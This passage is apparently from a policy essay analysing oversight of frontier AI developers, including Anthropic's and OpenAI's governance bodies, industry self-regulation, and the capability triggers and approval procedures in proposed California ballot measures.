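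These conditions are sensible, but the Board's members have an interest in promoting them because AI companies could become its new clients. The comparison is also weaker on timing, because Meta can restore a wrongly removed post months later with limited harm, while nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model's weights. A board for AI developers would therefore need the power to act before a release and would have to decide much faster than Meta's Board usually does. Yoshino and Lemos accept that content moderation differs from AI governance, but they argue that the basic problem of restraining a powerful private company is the same.

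### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation

Anthropic and OpenAI have built oversight into their ownership. Anthropic did so through the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, describes the Trust as an independent body of trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The Trust holds a special class of shares that pays no profits but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Another special share gives the company's seven founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters.

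The Trust chooses four of the board's seven directors and the founders effectively choose three, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The Trust's directors therefore have a majority of one. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recorded that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant in early October, before the share sale, and that the chief executive could break ties. If the Trust's three remaining directors had voted against the founders' three, chief executive Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote. The Trust could restore its majority by filling the seat.

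It is harder to tell who can overrule the Trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule it. The LessWrong post found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation as it stood before the sale. Its author inferred that any way of dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the most important limit on the Trust's independence.

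Yoshino and Lemos criticise this secrecy and the trustees' one-year terms. The trustees elect their own successors, which keeps shareholders out of the choice, but a trustee who needs re-election every year depends on the goodwill of the others. The founders also helped to select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

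Sources also differ on whether the Trust can stop a particular model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a trust that can halt company decisions. Frazier had seen no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model. Both could be right if the Trust acts through its directors. It can replace a majority of the board, and that majority can overrule the chief executive. But this is a slow way to stop a launch, and it works only if the directors hear about the danger in time. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair.

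The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, can order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The Foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove every director. OpenAI accepted the committee's powers in its October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, so its managers cannot quietly drop them.

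In ordinary cases, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses its risks and recommends safeguards. The committee's power is more like a right to object under a notice requirement than pre-approval, because a release can go ahead unless the committee steps in.

The overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's board weakens the committee's position. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has taken some steps to reduce the problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

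The committee does not publish its decisions, so outsiders have little evidence of how it uses its powers. An essay in Just Security criticizes the committee for not preventing OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT, although former employees and others had urged caution. The committee may have examined the features and found them acceptable, or it may never have considered them, so their release does not prove that it failed. The essay's stronger objection is that the public cannot find out which happened.

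A board with clear legal power can still give way under pressure. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The case shows that a company's staff and investors can defeat a board whose decisions they refuse to accept. It is not evidence of how a board would fare in a dispute over a dangerous model, because an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. A state commission would be less exposed to this pressure, since its orders would still apply if every employee threatened to resign.

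### FINRA and its imitators

An industry can also pay for a body that oversees all its members. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. As a self-regulatory organisation, FINRA sets and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

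Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, so they cannot escape its rules by resigning. When FINRA wants a new rule, it normally files a draft with the SEC, which invites public comments and decides whether to approve it. FINRA inspects firms and can demand their records. If it finds a violation, it can fine a firm or bar an individual from the industry. Either can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can remove its directors for serious misconduct.

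FINRA does fairly well on the five tests. Its members fund it, but the fees are compulsory, and people from outside the industry hold more board seats than people from inside. It can compel firms to provide information, and its decisions bind them. Much of this strength comes from the law that makes firms join and from the agency that oversees FINRA.

Several people have proposed something similar for AI. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, did so in July 2026, and Bloomberg reported on a plan at the US Treasury. In September, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the three companies wanted to launch their own body by early 2027. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not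 said how it would enforce any of this.

The original plan for the body included federal oversight, but it stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. The current plan copies FINRA's industry funding but has no equivalent of the SEC, which oversees FINRA. Without a law behind the body, no company would have to join, members could leave if they disliked a decision, and no public official would approve its rules or hear appeals.

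An AI authority funded by industry fees would have more trouble staying independent because there are so few leading developers. No single brokerage can hurt FINRA much by threatening to withhold its fees, because thousands of others pay too. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic split the cost of an AI authority equally, each would provide a third of its budget. They might watch one another closely, since none would want a rival to gain from breaking the rules. But they could also agree on standards that suit all three and that a smaller competitor could not afford to meet.

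Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing in place of a regulator controlled by the White House. The concern about White House control is reasonable, because a president who could direct such a regulator might use it to favour some companies over others. However, this concern supports giving a supervisor legal protection from the president rather than having no supervisor.

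The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a more competitive system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

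Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers. Under Ball's proposal, the hospital generally could not sue the developer for failing to prevent the misuse, though it could try if the developer had no certificate. This protection gives developers a strong incentive to join, which the Standards Authority does not offer. But it also shifts part of the cost of misuse from developers to victims, so it serves the public only if the certifiers' standards prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would.

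Developers that can choose among several certifiers have a reason to pick the most lenient, which gives certifiers a reason to relax their standards to win customers. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities also paid the agencies to rate them. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that the government could withdraw the licence of a certifier that neglected its duties. To use that power well, officials would need to know enough about AI to recognise poor work.

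### Capture and the need for expertise

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator drifts towards serving the companies it regulates. This can happen without bribery. Staff who spend every day with a company's engineers, rely on them for information and may hope to work with them later can come to see problems as the company does. Critics of industry-run bodies argue that these serve the industry from the start. Stan reports that Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the idea. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the White House accord commits developers to hiring outside auditors but lets them define the scope of their own oversight.

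The main objection to excluding everyone with recent industry experience from a board is that only the industry can supply the necessary expertise. Developers employ many of the people who best understand frontier models, and only they have full access to models before release. They can also pay far more than a government agency. Without industry experience, a board might not understand what it was approving, or might miss a danger that an insider would notice.

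This reply is partly right, but it combines two needs, access to information and skilled people. A board can obtain access to models and records through legal powers such as subpoenas, without giving companies any say over its decisions. Skilled people are harder to find, but a board can pay competitive salaries, as Oldham's text allows, and consult company engineers as witnesses or advisers. Neither need requires letting the industry choose the members or control the budget. The case for industry experience is stronger for technical staff than for voting members.

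Outside evaluators offer another source of expertise. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling on all frontier AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them and examine their models, training methods and safeguards. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations or do other significant business with them, payment should not depend on the findings, and the evaluators should keep full control over what they write.

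These conditions cover evaluators' ties to AI companies, but Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that they omit evaluators' ties to one another and to their funders. He argues that many of the Forum's 12 member organisations belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the research on AI risk. He also points to people who have moved between these groups and the industry. For example, the head of the evaluation group Guidelight was previously OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and ran the AI programme at the philanthropic organisation Longview.

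Such links make evaluators more likely to share assumptions, including about which risks deserve attention. They do not show that any evaluation was wrong, and in a young field the same people will naturally turn up in several places. Ramarao's expert committee could also have had shared assumptions, since three of its nine members would have come from technology safety or ethics organisations. Her strict financial rules applied to the candidates on the list but not to the committee that drew it up. The Forum's letter suggests a partial remedy, which is for companies to admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise and let them make their disagreements public. This would work better if the organisations also had different funders.

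## What counts as an expansion of capability

Even an independent board can review only the changes that companies bring to it, so an approval rule needs a trigger, a test for when a company must seek approval. AI developers constantly train new models, fix faults, connect models to other software, cut prices and sign up customers. A board that had to approve every such change would be overwhelmed by trivial requests. But if companies decided for themselves which changes mattered, they could leave out the ones a board might refuse.

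A capability expansion is an increase, large enough to trigger review, in what a system can do, how independently it acts or how widely people use it. Nobody can measure the danger of a change directly, so drafters look for something measurable that usually rises with it. Broad descriptions are hard to apply. Ramarao, for example, defined "transformative technology" as technology with "potential to fundamentally alter economic, social, political, or governance structures", which gives an engineer little help in deciding whether a particular update needs review.

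Oldham was more specific. His frontier measure told the new commission to define capability expansion by regulation, and supplied interim criteria to use until then. A company would have met them by doing any of the following:

- training or deploying a system using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 50% more than its previous most capable system, whichever was lower;
- showing a gain of 20% or more on any of four standard tests (MMLU, HumanEval, MATH and GSM8K) or a successor the commission chose;
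- deploying to more than five million new California users within six months;
- deploying for the first time in California in healthcare diagnosis, legal or financial advice, control of critical infrastructure, weapons or law enforcement;
- letting a system operate for more than 24 hours without a human check-in or approval;
- enabling a system to modify, copy or repeatedly improve itself;
- removing or materially weakening safeguards that earlier versions had.

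The flaws in these expansion criteria matter because Oldham set no end date for them. His interim definition of a highly capable system would have lapsed 150 days after the commission began work, but the criteria could have stayed in force for years if the commission had worked slowly.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. Engineers plan it in advance, so a company can check before training whether a model would trigger the pre-approval requirement. More compute has also generally produced more capable models.

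Oldham's limit for a company's next system is either 50% more compute than its most capable system used or 10²⁶ operations, whichever is lower. After a system trained with 2×10²⁵ operations, the limit would have been 3×10²⁵. After one trained with 5×10²⁶, it would have been 10²⁶, so a new run just over a fifth as large as the last would still have counted as an expansion. Once a company's best system had used more than about 6.7×10²⁵ operations, only the fixed limit would have applied.

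Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ operations, which is already five times Oldham's limit of 10²⁶. It estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. After one more year at that rate, the largest run would use 2.5×10²⁷ operations, and Oldham's limit would apply to models trained with 4% of that. Writing "whichever is higher" would have fixed this problem, but a company whose best system used 2×10²⁵ operations could then have increased its compute fivefold without telling anyone.

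A compute limit can waste time by requiring reports on too many modest models, but it can also miss a dangerous one, which is worse. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four ways to reach frontier capability below a training limit: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute when the model answers. With the last method, a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that a system trained on certain kinds of data may be dangerous in one field despite poor general scores. It cites training compute as an example of a proxy that can fail, and instead defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

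A company could also misreport its compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing regimes rely on companies' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. When Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, it had to estimate the compute of some from their test scores because their developers had disclosed too little. A developer might hide a large training run by splitting it among several small computing clusters, a technique that *The Closing Window* (2026) treats as a main threat to training limits.

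Experts also disagree on the right compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements. Four of them name a limit above which training would be banned, and these limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Compute is still useful as an easy first screen. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) suggests using it to set a minimum level of control, which tests of the finished model can raise.

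### Benchmark scores and new abilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. It measures what a model can do, however the developer achieved it. No score can exceed 100%, so a model's score can rise by 20% only if it starts at 83.3% or lower. If Oldham meant 20 percentage points, it must start at 80% or lower.

OpenAI's models had passed both limits on all four tests well before Oldham filed his measure in December 2025. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in 2023. The other scores below are for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Its MATH score comes from a 500-problem sample.

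| Benchmark | Content | OpenAI's score | Largest relative gain still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 93% | 7.5% |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 88% | 13.6% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 98% | 2.0% |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems in words | 92% | 8.7% |

If its new models were compared with its own best scores, OpenAI could therefore never have met this trigger again, even with a model that far outperformed every expert. The other leading developers were in much the same position. Oldham did not specify a baseline, so a commission could have compared a new small model with an old small one and found a 20% gain. But this would have caught minor products and missed the most capable ones.

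The commission could have named harder tests by simple notice, but percentage gains would still have been a misleading measure of improvement. On a hard new benchmark, a rise from 10% to 12% is a 20% gain and would have required review. A rise from 80% to 95% removes three-quarters of the errors but is only an 18.75% gain, so it would not have required review. A fixed percentage threshold needs a scale on which equal steps always represent equal improvement, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has one.

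Companies could also manipulate the result. A developer that trained an early model on a benchmark's published questions would inflate its starting score and leave no room for a 20% gain later. A developer could also skip the test, since the trigger applied only to gains that a company demonstrated.

Newly shown abilities come closer to what worries people, such as a model that can design a dangerous virus or break into a power company's network. Oldham required the commission's permanent definition to cover abilities that were on an official list of significant capabilities and that a company's systems had not shown before. Toh and Jain consider tests for dangerous abilities more accurate than compute or general benchmarks, but more expensive.

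A list can include only abilities that someone has thought of, and a failed test may mean only that the testers did not find the right instructions. A "not shown before" standard also leaves out reliability. If one model breaks into a network once in a hundred attempts and its successor does so every time, the successor is far more dangerous even though the ability is not new. A company could avoid this trigger by testing less, so the rule would work only if the commission made the tests compulsory.

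The interim list named only one group of abilities, broadly worded as those involving self-modification, copying and self-improvement. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments for their next models, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Oldham did not specify how much of the development work people must do or approve before it no longer counts as "recursive self-improvement", so two companies doing the same thing could have reached opposite conclusions.

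### Hours without supervision

Oldham's autonomy trigger is based on how long a system runs without a human check-in. A system that runs for 25 hours meets it, whether it is redesigning a computer chip or sorting email. The trigger measures how long a mistake could go unnoticed, which matters, but not how difficult the work is or how much damage the system could do in the first hour.

It is easy to confuse this with a better-known measure, the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

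P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half. A two-hour time horizon therefore means the model should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

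METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon is not the length of time a model can act alone, and that AI agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent that did 40 hours of a person's programming work in eight hours would not meet Oldham's 24-hour trigger, but a simple program that sorted email unattended for a month would. A company could avoid the trigger by having an employee click "continue" every 23 hours, because the interim criteria did not specify what a check-in had to involve.

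A time horizon would be a better guide to ability, but it is too imprecise for a sharp legal limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the law required review at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether that model needed it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, could move an estimate by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured 24 hours could then be anything from about 10 to 55. The rate of growth was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

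Longer tasks help only partly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) used a new set of tasks in November, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes that most of the human completion times for those tasks are estimates. Equal multiples of task length also do not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A law that required review at every doubling would therefore treat some small advances like large ones.

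The measure is also a poor guide to work whose results are hard to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 and 41 times longer than the horizons on real work inside the two companies. This gap is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a forecast of what AI can do in an ordinary office. The gap is less reassuring about a field like hacking, because an attacker can easily check whether the attack worked.

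### Users, fields and safeguards

The remaining triggers concern how people use a system rather than how capable it is. Five million new users would be roughly one in eight Californians, so the user trigger catches products that spread very fast. It misses a model that a few hundred people use to do serious harm. A company could stay below the limit by adding 4.9 million users every six months, or by selling through other companies' apps and arguing that those apps' users were not its own. A developer also decides when to train a model but not how popular it becomes, so a company with an unexpected success might have had to stop accepting new users until it had given notice.

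The reason to list sensitive fields is that the same error does more damage in a hospital than in a video game. But people already ask general chatbots about their symptoms and contracts, and Oldham did not say whether answering them counts as deploying in healthcare or law. A company could argue that its terms of use forbid diagnosis, whatever its customers do. Because only the first deployment in each field counted, a company could also start with a small trial of a weak model, then deploy a far more powerful successor without it counting as an expansion under this test.

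The trigger for weakened safeguards covers a case that every other measure misses, where the model stays the same but the company removes a filter that stopped it from explaining how to make a nerve agent. It does not cover a model that becomes more dangerous while its safeguards stay the same. It could also discourage useful corrections, because relaxing a filter that blocks ordinary questions about medicine doses might count as a material weakening. A company could evade the rule by replacing a safeguard and claiming the new one is equally strong, which an outsider could check only by testing both.

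### Hard cases

Suppose a company produces a model that is no more capable than its best one but costs a tenth as much to run. Customers can then run ten copies for the same money, which helps both small businesses and fraudsters. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, so this case is common. Under Oldham's interim criteria, whether the cheaper model triggered review would have depended on its training compute, even if its capability and running cost were the same. Training it with 1.2×10²⁶ operations would have triggered review, while using 8×10²⁵ would not, provided the company's best system had used more than about 5.3×10²⁵ and no other trigger applied.

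The opposite problem arises when a model becomes more capable without further training, because the developer lets it reason for longer or has it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari found that the main existing compute thresholds do not mention compute at the time of use. Oldham's phrase "training or deploying a system using compute exceeding" the limit might cover it, but the meaning is unclear. If the phrase refers to all the compute a service uses, almost any popular product would eventually exceed the limit. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs roughly 200 billion operations per token (a word or part of a word), so it would reach 10²⁶ operations after 500 trillion tokens. With 100 million people each using 50,000 tokens a day, that would take 100 days. If the phrase refers to a single request, no product would come close to the limit. A more useful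 rule would compare the compute used per task with the amount used in the last review.

Internal use would have fallen outside the triggers based on users and probably those based on fields, but not the others. Oldham's compute test applied to training as well as deployment, so a large new model would have counted before any employee used it. It is harder to cover a model that staff later make much more useful for AI research by giving it tools, more computing time and permission to run experiments, since this could happen without a new training run or a public launch. The commission might have learned of it only from an audit or a whistleblower. Europe has a similar gap in practice. Ansari notes that the AI Act covers internal use, with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out in detail what this requires of developers while a model is running.

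Oldham rightly counted publishing a model's weights as an expansion of capability, even though it does not make the model itself more capable. Toh and Jain point out that the developer cannot monitor downloaded copies or update their safeguards, and cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Safety tests on the original are therefore a poor guide to what others may turn it into. But Oldham's rule, read literally, might also have covered the small models that Google publishes for phones and laptops, which carry much less risk.

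Many small updates can add up to a large one. A company could start with a system trained with 2×10²⁵ operations and train four successors, each with 49% more compute than the last. The fourth would use about 9.9×10²⁵, almost five times the original amount, and none of the four would meet the compute trigger. Oldham foresaw the problem and required the commission to consider cumulative effects in its permanent definition, but he left them out of the interim criteria. The simplest remedy is to compare each new system with the last one the commission reviewed, rather than the last one the company built.

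Oldham included an exception that let a company skip notice if it reasonably determined, and recorded in writing, that a change did not materially increase the risk of any harm the measure covered. This would have exempted most small models and minor corrections. It would also have left part of the decision to the company, which might sincerely underestimate a danger. The commission could audit these records, but a wrong decision counted as a violation only if the company had acted in bad faith.

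### Revision and fair notice

Defenders of Oldham's approach can reply that the commission would have corrected bad triggers. It would have had to review its definition of capability expansion at least once a year, and within 90 days of evidence that the criteria were missing important advances or that smaller advances were causing real harm. In an emergency, four commissioners could have started a faster process. Changes made that way would have taken effect on publication and lapsed after 180 days unless the commission confirmed them.

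The shorter deadline would have been essential, because tests can become outdated in much less than a year. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks used to calculate its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, so METR needed a larger set. By March, Cotra described the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it.

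Companies can object that they need to know the rules before they commit money. A large training run takes months and is very expensive, and a developer that starts one lawfully should not learn halfway through that it needs permission. Oldham gave companies 90 days to comply if a new definition of a highly capable system brought them under the law for the first time. He included no such period for changes to the expansion criteria, so companies already covered could have found themselves needing permission in the middle of a run. They could have challenged unclear criteria in court, where judges would have decided for themselves whether the companies had fair notice instead of deferring to the commission.

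The objection is strong against vague criteria and mid-project changes, but weak against regular updates to published numbers, which businesses already handle in tax and environmental law. The commission could have applied the criteria in force when a training run began and used its emergency powers if the finished model turned out to be dangerous. It could also have ruled in advance on planned changes. Oldham's measure let a company ask whether it was covered, and a similar procedure for an update whose status was unclear would have given the company an answer before it spent the money.

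## How approval would work, step by step

Once a planned change counts as a capability expansion, a review begins. Its outcome depends on who has to prove what, by when, and what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. Suppose a San Francisco company that began as a charity, as OpenAI did, wants to release a model that is far better than its last one at breaking into computer networks. Oldham's frontier measure and Ramarao's charity measure would both have applied to the company. Both also covered the training of much more capable models, so the company would probably have faced one review before training and another before release. The example below follows the second review.

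### Notice and delay in Oldham's frontier measure

Oldham would require every frontier company to keep a mostly public protection plan showing how it would prevent, reduce or compensate for five kinds of harm: job losses, safety risks, loss of human control over AI, damage to democracy and concentration of power. The commission would certify a company for a year if it met "Demonstrated Best Practices" for all five. Oldham defined these as practices that at least one frontier company had already used successfully and that others of comparable size could feasibly adopt.

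A certified company would file a short notice at least 14 days before the release. If it filed on 1 March, it could release the model on 15 March, and only an emergency order could stop it. An uncertified company would have to wait longer and explain more. Its notice would describe the model, assess the potential harms and commit the company to precautions. The timetable would then run as follows:

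1. **1 March.** The company files its notice.
2. **31 March.** This is the last practical day for the commission to send the company a draft assessment of the harms, because the company has 15 days to reply.
3. **15 April.** The 45 days end. The commission must have objected, ordered a delay or asked for more information, or the company may release the model.
4. **12 October.** A delay order issued on 15 April expires, because no order may last more than 180 days.

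To order a delay, the commission would have to make all of these findings in writing:

- the company's protection plan is materially inadequate for at least one of the five harms;
- at least one certified company has shown that better practices are feasible for companies of comparable size;
- the weakness creates a material risk of harm;
- delay is necessary to keep the company from getting ahead of certified competitors that have better protections.

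Suppose the company lets anyone use the model's hacking abilities, while a certified rival checks the identity of customers who ask for similar help. The commission could delay the release and tell the company to introduce an equivalent safeguard, citing the rival's checks as proof that this is feasible. If the company showed on 1 June that it had done so, the commission would have 30 days to act on that evidence.

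If no company checked identities, the commission could not delay the release, even if its own experts thought the omission reckless. Oldham ruled out delays over weaknesses in any area where no company had shown better practices. He also barred the commission from delaying the whole industry at once.

This is why the procedure is comparative delay and not pre-approval. A pre-approval authority asks whether a model is safe enough, whereas Oldham's commission would have asked whether a company was behind its competitors on protection and about to overtake them on capability. The official summary of the commission measure, the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), requires frontier companies to "notify" the commission before an expansion, while the summary of Oldham's other measure, on public benefit, requires them to obtain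 approval.

The comparison gives companies a reason to adopt better safeguards before their rivals do. A developer that pays for a better safeguard can expect the commission to hold back uncertified rivals that lack it. Companies could try to avoid an expensive safeguard by all declining to adopt it, but any one of them could then gain by adopting it. The incentive fails when a safeguard costs more than a rival's delay is worth.

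The fourth finding leaves a more serious gap. If a certified competitor already sells an equally capable hacking model with strong safeguards, our company's release would not put it ahead of that competitor. The commission would then struggle to justify a delay, even though criminals would choose our company's model for its weak safeguards. The commission also could not have ordered a delay until it had certified its first company.

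Oldham left some of the procedure unclear. An uncertified company could proceed if the commission "does not object" within 45 days, but the four findings and the 180-day limit applied only to delay orders. Under a literal reading, the commission could have objected without making the findings and left the company waiting indefinitely. The company would have replied that only a delay order could stop it. Breaching a delay or emergency order carried a fine of up to 20% of California revenue, while ignoring an objection without such an order risked at most the general fine of $50 million.

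The reach of a delay order was uncertain too. Oldham specified that nothing in his measure required a company to change the system it offers to users outside California. A company could therefore have argued that a delay covered only Californians, then released the model everywhere else, including to hackers who could attack California from abroad.

Emergency orders were the commission's only power that did not depend on comparing a company with its rivals. The commission could issue one on substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophic harm, an imminent loss of human control, or active circumvention of required safety controls. Under the interim definition, catastrophic harm included the deaths of ten people, or damage to critical infrastructure that cut off essential services to more than 100,000 Californians for over a day. The harm had to have happened already or be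 imminently likely. An order would expire after 14 days unless the commission held a hearing and extended it by up to 60 days. A company that challenged an order could get a court hearing within 72 hours.

This power suits an attack in progress better than a planned release. A test showing that the model can break into a power company's network does not show that anyone is about to use it to do so. For such a model, the commission's best option would have been to write a regulation requiring approval for high-risk expansions. Oldham set no deadline or standard for that approval, so a determined commission could have brought pre-approval back for the most dangerous models.

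### Approval in Ramarao's charity measure

Ramarao's measure would have made the same company apply to the oversight board and wait for a "determination of consistency", a finding that the expansion is consistent with the company's charitable mission and public safety. The board would have had 90 days to decide once the application was complete, or longer if it explained why in writing. The measure did not limit the length of an extension or specify who decides when an application is complete.

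If the company held a valid certificate, the board would have had to approve the release unless it found at least one of these problems:

- the release would create unacceptable risks to "Safety and Security";
- it would be inconsistent with the charitable mission;
- the company had failed to put adequate safety measures in place;
- the release would not be in the public interest.

The board could have refused the hacking model because the company did not check its customers' identities, even if no other developer ran such checks. It could also have approved the release with conditions, such as offering the model only to vetted security firms at first, which would probably have been more attractive than a flat refusal.

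These grounds are broad. Ramarao's definition of "Safety and Security" covers ten subjects, including privacy, discrimination, environmental sustainability and job losses without adequate mitigation, and she did not define the public interest. A board could in principle have refused a harmless model because of its electricity use. Broad grounds would help the board respond to dangers that nobody foresaw in 2025, but a company would have to guess what its application needed to show.

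A company without a certificate would have faced contradictory rules. Under one provision, the board could approve its expansion if it had made substantial progress towards compliance and committed to finishing by a set date. Under another, a company without a valid certificate "shall not receive" a determination. Ramarao instructed courts to resolve ambiguities in favour of protecting charitable assets and the public, so the ban would probably have prevailed. Revoking a certificate would then have stopped all further expansion at once.

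A company could challenge a refusal in court within 30 days, but the refusal would stay in force during the case unless a judge suspended it. Even a suspension might not help much, because the company would still lack approval. For models already in use, the board could order a company to suspend deployment if there was an imminent risk of serious harm. Such an order would require five of the board's seven votes and would lapse after ten days unless a court extended it at the board's request.

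Approval would also have taken a long time to begin. Until the board issued its first regulations, companies would only have had to give 90 days' notice of an expansion. The deadlines allowed 300 days to seat the board and another year to write the regulations. The strictest of the three initiatives, if passed in November 2026, could therefore have required only notice until the end of August 2028.

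Oldham's public benefit measure, No. 25-0033, would also have required approval. The Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Public Benefit Corporations and Nonprofits Engaged in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) applies the requirement to companies "substantially expanding AI system capabilities". The Legislative Analyst's Office adds that the commission could issue binding directives and emergency orders, and that the state's Department of Justice would use the commission's powers until the commission was ready. Neither official account gives a deadline, a burden of proof or a rule for what happens if the commission does not answer. But few executives would have treated silence as permission, because wilfully expanding without authorisation would have risked prison and a fine of up to $10 million or twice the financial gain.

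### Who has to prove what, and who loses by waiting

Safety evidence is often inconclusive, and approval then depends on who has the burden of proof. For example, a model might break into a realistic test network in three attempts out of ten, but only with an expert's help, and the testers might disagree about whether an ordinary criminal could do the same.

Under Oldham's frontier measure, the commission has to prove its case, so a release goes ahead if doubt remains. Under Ramarao's measure, the board must likewise find a problem before it can refuse a certified company, so doubt should again favour the company. In practice, though, "not in the public interest" is much easier to establish than Oldham's four findings, and a court would usually uphold the board's factual conclusions if substantial evidence supported them. Only an uncertified company would clearly have had to prove something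 itself, namely that it was complying or well on the way to complying.

The measures differ more sharply when the authority does nothing. If Oldham's commission missed its deadline, the law would treat the expansion as approved, and a company could ask a Sacramento court to confirm this. A timely request for more information would prevent automatic approval, but Oldham barred the commission from using excessive requests to block a release. Ramarao's measure had no automatic approval, so if her board missed its deadline, the company would have had to keep waiting or find another legal way to force a decision.

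Without enough staff, Oldham's commission would therefore have let almost everything through, while Ramarao's board would have let nothing through. Developers would have had reason to want the board fully staffed, but not the commission. Ramarao's board also depended on the legislature to release its money, so legislators could have held up OpenAI's new models by failing to pass the board's budget.

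Automatic approval protects companies from slow officials. A company that has followed the rules should not lose months because an agency cannot hire enough staff. This argument is weakest for publishing weights, which nobody can undo. A sensible rule would treat an agency's silence as approval for offering access to a model over the internet, but require explicit approval before a company publishes the weights. Neither Oldham nor Ramarao made this distinction.

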